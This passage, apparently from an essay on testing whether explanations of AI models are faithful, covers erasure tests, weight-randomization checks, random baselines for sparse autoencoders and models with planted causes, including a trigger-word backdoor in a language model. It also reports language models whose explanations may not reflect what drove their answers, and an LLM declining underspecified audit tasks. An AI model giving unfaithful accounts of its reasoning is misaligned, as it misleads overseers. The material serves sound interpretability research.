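*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general measure of how wrong an explanation is. Researchers choose a set of questions about the predictor, work out the answer that the explanation implies to each, and average the errors:

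$$L(e) = \operatorname{average}_q\ \big|\,\text{predictor's answer to } q - \text{answer implied by } e\,\big|$$

The scorer's answers to "What would the score be without the debt?" and "What would it be with a different postcode?" are 0.7 and 0.2. Someone who takes the explanation "debt" to mean that debt accounts for the whole score would answer 0 and 0.9, an average error of 0.7. The surrogate's average error is zero. Once researchers have fixed the questions, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error, which explanation does best is a matter of fact. Sellers could still choose questions that favour their explanation, so *Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers report their choices.

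The surrogate is exact only because this scorer is a weighted sum. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand, so that they knew how each one worked, and tested common explainers on them. The basic version of LIME had an average squared error of 0.000 on a weighted sum, 0.099 when one feature changed the weight of another, and 0.179 when some features cancelled others out. Part of that error may come from how Lee and colleagues worked out the right answers, which was by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually zero. When features interact, LIME, occlusion and Shapley values divide a shared effect in different ways, and none of them is simply wrong.

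### Built-in explanations need the same tests

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. They want researchers to apply the same standard and the same tests to built-in explanations as to post hoc ones. The bottleneck with the false label shows why. Madsen and colleagues give a real example, neural module networks, which answer a question by assembling a readable program from parts with names such as "find" and "filter". Each part is a small black box, with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests.

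Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude people's opinions of an explanation from tests of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer for a text classifier that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the classifier had used none of the highlighted items. The radiologists' better performance with saliency masks is therefore evidence that the masks were useful, but not that they were faithful.

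This rule still allows a bank to compare a "debt" unit with applicants' bank statements. Labeling the unit "debt" implies that it represents what people mean by debt, and people can say what they mean by that even though they can't say how the scorer should reason.

### Changing the cause, or changing the explanation

The first test in the loan example, changing the stated cause, needs only the predictor, so it works however the system's parts are connected. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways of grading the result. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output moves when the tester erases the features the explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency measures how well those features alone preserve the output. Erasing debt lowers the score by 0.2, and keeping only debt lowers it by 0.7, so "debt" does badly on both measures. For "postcode", the two figures are reversed, so it does well on both.

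Erasing a feature can create an application unlike any real one, such as a person with no debt and large monthly repayments, and the scorer may behave oddly on it. Erasing one feature at a time also misses a cause when another was enough to produce the same result, as when either of two bad ratings would have led to a refusal. *Dead Salmons* calls this overdetermination, considers it common in neural networks, and recommends asking more varied questions about the predictor.

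An explanation can also pass a test because it says very little. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests an explanation by having an evaluator use it to predict what a model will do in new situations. It derives those situations from the explanation's statements, so an explanation that makes a few simple statements may get an easier test. The paper therefore recommends reading the score together with a measure of informativeness. For example, "With no debt and a different postcode, you would have been approved" is true of the loan scorer and would pass, but it omits that the postcode alone made the difference.

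Changing the explanation, and watching whether the prediction follows, is suited to bottlenecks and to claims about a network's internal variables. The risk is that altering almost any internal number will change the output somewhat, whatever that number represents. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes subtracting the effect of a matched control:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

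Here $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of altering the variable that supposedly represents *C*, and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of a similar alteration that carries no information about *C*.

Eftekharizadeh used this standard to examine how language models explain answers they have already given. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the later run, in which the model explains its answer, also uses the information about which option the expert chose. In the most promising case, a pattern in the model's internal numbers identified that option very accurately, and altering the pattern affected the explanation run more than altering a random one did. However, altering a pattern fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels produced 61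 to 76 per cent of the same effect, so the result was weaker evidence that the explanation run uses the information than it would normally seem.

None of the three kinds of evidence tested in those models passed its control. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the alterations compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the causal link is "not established", since the models might use the information in a way the tests didn't cover. A bank that alters an internal "debt" variable should run the same procedure on shuffled debt records and count only the difference between the two results as evidence about debt.

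### Randomizing the weights

If an explanation describes what a model learned, it should change when that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and compared the explanations before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing a gradient, produced nearly the same picture whether the weights were trained or random. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

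The loan scorer is a simple case for the test. If the bank replaced the weights 0.2 and 0.7 with −0.4 and 1.1, the surrogate would report the new weights, but a program that printed "debt" after every refusal would still print "debt".

Passing this test is weak evidence, because an explainer that returned random noise would pass too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that noise gets nearly the best possible score on a common measure of the change between two pictures. They also showed that a faithful explanation may rightly change little when later layers are randomized. If a network's early layers discard a patch of lake, no later layer can use it, whatever its weights, so the explanation should still mark the lake as unimportant. In networks with connections that bypass individual layers, randomizing one layer may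 hardly alter the output.

Failing the randomization test is not conclusive either. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of an image to see which ones mattered, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient methods that had beaten it on randomization. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results depend on the task. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Randomization is therefore best used to expose explainers that ignore the model, and is a poor way to rank the others.

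Random baselines have since raised doubts about sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to language models with random weights. In many settings, the features' automated interpretability scores were close to those for trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They either fixed some of its components at random values or let them move only a limited distance from random starting values.

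| Measure | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the internal numbers | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing a chosen fact by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most, because editing a feature and getting the predicted result is the usual evidence that the feature is real. A good score on such edits now needs to be compared with a random baseline. Trained features may still be meaningful, because one of the baselines let each direction move until its cosine similarity to its starting direction fell to 0.8, which leaves considerable room for learning.

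*Dead Salmons* turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. To avoid similar results, researchers can repeat their whole analysis on, say, 20 randomized networks. If the trained network gives a stronger result than all of them, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. The test rules out only the alternative that the randomized networks represent. A comparison with fully random weights shows whether training mattered, but not whether the trained network computes a concept or merely carries it over from the input.

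### Planting a known cause

For most models, nobody has a correct explanation to compare a proposed one with. Researchers can get one by building a model around a known mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to do this: translating a simple program directly into a network's weights, or training an ordinary network in a way that forces it to follow a chosen mechanism.

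In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that relied on misleading signals in images. Three types of post hoc explanation failed to reveal this reliance when the user didn't know what to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that score input features also sometimes indicated a misleading signal in models that didn't use one. A fair test therefore needs to include models that don't rely on a misleading signal, to count false alarms.

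Lee and colleagues trained a language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They measured the share of total importance each explainer assigned to that word, where the ideal share was 1. A second version of the model responded to the trigger more reliably.

| Explainer | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation (deleting one word at a time) | 0.078 | 1.000 |
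| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| SHAP, by fitting a linear formula | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The poor results in the first column may be partly due to the model, since an explainer shouldn't attribute a response entirely to a trigger that only partly controls it. A tester has to confirm that the model uses the planted cause before blaming the explainer. In the second column, ablation has an advantage because a single word controls the output. Tests like these can also find software faults. On another of their networks, Lee and colleagues traced the bad score of a method called DeepLIFT to a popular library's implementation of it, and the error disappeared when they corrected the implementation.

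In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested a language model's accounts of its own choices by planting the causes of those choices. They trained GPT-4o on the choices of 100 imaginary people between options such as loans or flats. Each person gave five attributes random weights, which never appeared in the training text. The model learned to choose in nearly the same way, and the weights it used had a correlation of 0.84 with the planted ones. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. Its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it used, compared with 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which had not learned these preferences and could only guess.

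Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74, including for decisions that this training had left out. Squaring the correlations shows that the reports accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights before the extra training and about 55 per cent after it, which still leaves about 45 per cent unexplained. The reports also explain a general pattern of choice, so even a perfect correlation would not show that the model can report what decided a particular case.

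An explainer can score much higher when it can run experiments. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In some networks they planted a relationship that no one could guess from medical knowledge, such as a risk that rose only when two made-up laboratory values were both high. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to explain each network. With a tool for running calculations, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted, but that is too few runs to rule out a false-alarm rate of around 15 per cent.

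Astra did just as well when the tool gave it only the network's predictions as when it could also use the weights. Its success therefore concerns the network's input-output function, not the steps by which the network computes it. In another test, Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two small networks and reversed the signs of half of them, which changed the weights but not the function. Astra, reading the weights without any tool, reported the same relationships at almost the same strengths, as it should if it is explaining the function.

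The study also tested requests that left out part of the claim. Liu and Yang asked Astra to find groups of patients whose predicted risk was higher or lower than their other characteristics implied, or to repair the network. Without the calculation tool, and with only a one-sentence general instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 such tasks, often objecting that "higher or lower" had no meaning without a reference. That objection was mathematically correct, and a bank's auditor could fairly raise it too. When a longer instruction told Astra to choose a sensible reference and name it, it declined none of 24.

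If a method finds a cause planted in a model, it can find causes of that kind in similar models. Its explanation of a real scorer could still be wrong, because the real causes may be of a kind nobody thought to plant.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Jacovi and Goldberg expect any readable explanation to be wrong about some inputs, so they propose asking whether it is faithful enough for a given task or group of inputs. Answering that requires a threshold, and Löfström and colleagues found no accepted thresholds in any of the surveys they examined.

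A threshold that suits one purpose can be wrong for another. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as found if the explanation gave its direction correctly and at least half its true strength. That is reasonable for finding out whether a hidden relationship exists. But for the loan scorer, the same threshold would pass a surrogate that reported 0.2 for debt and 0.35 for the postcode. This surrogate gives the refused applicant 0.55, which is correctly a refusal. Without the debt it gives 0.35, so the applicant would expect approval after paying the debt off. The real score would then be 0.7, and the bank would refuse the loan again. An explanation in a letter to an applicant should therefore be judged by whether it predicts the right decision after each change it might lead the applicant to make.
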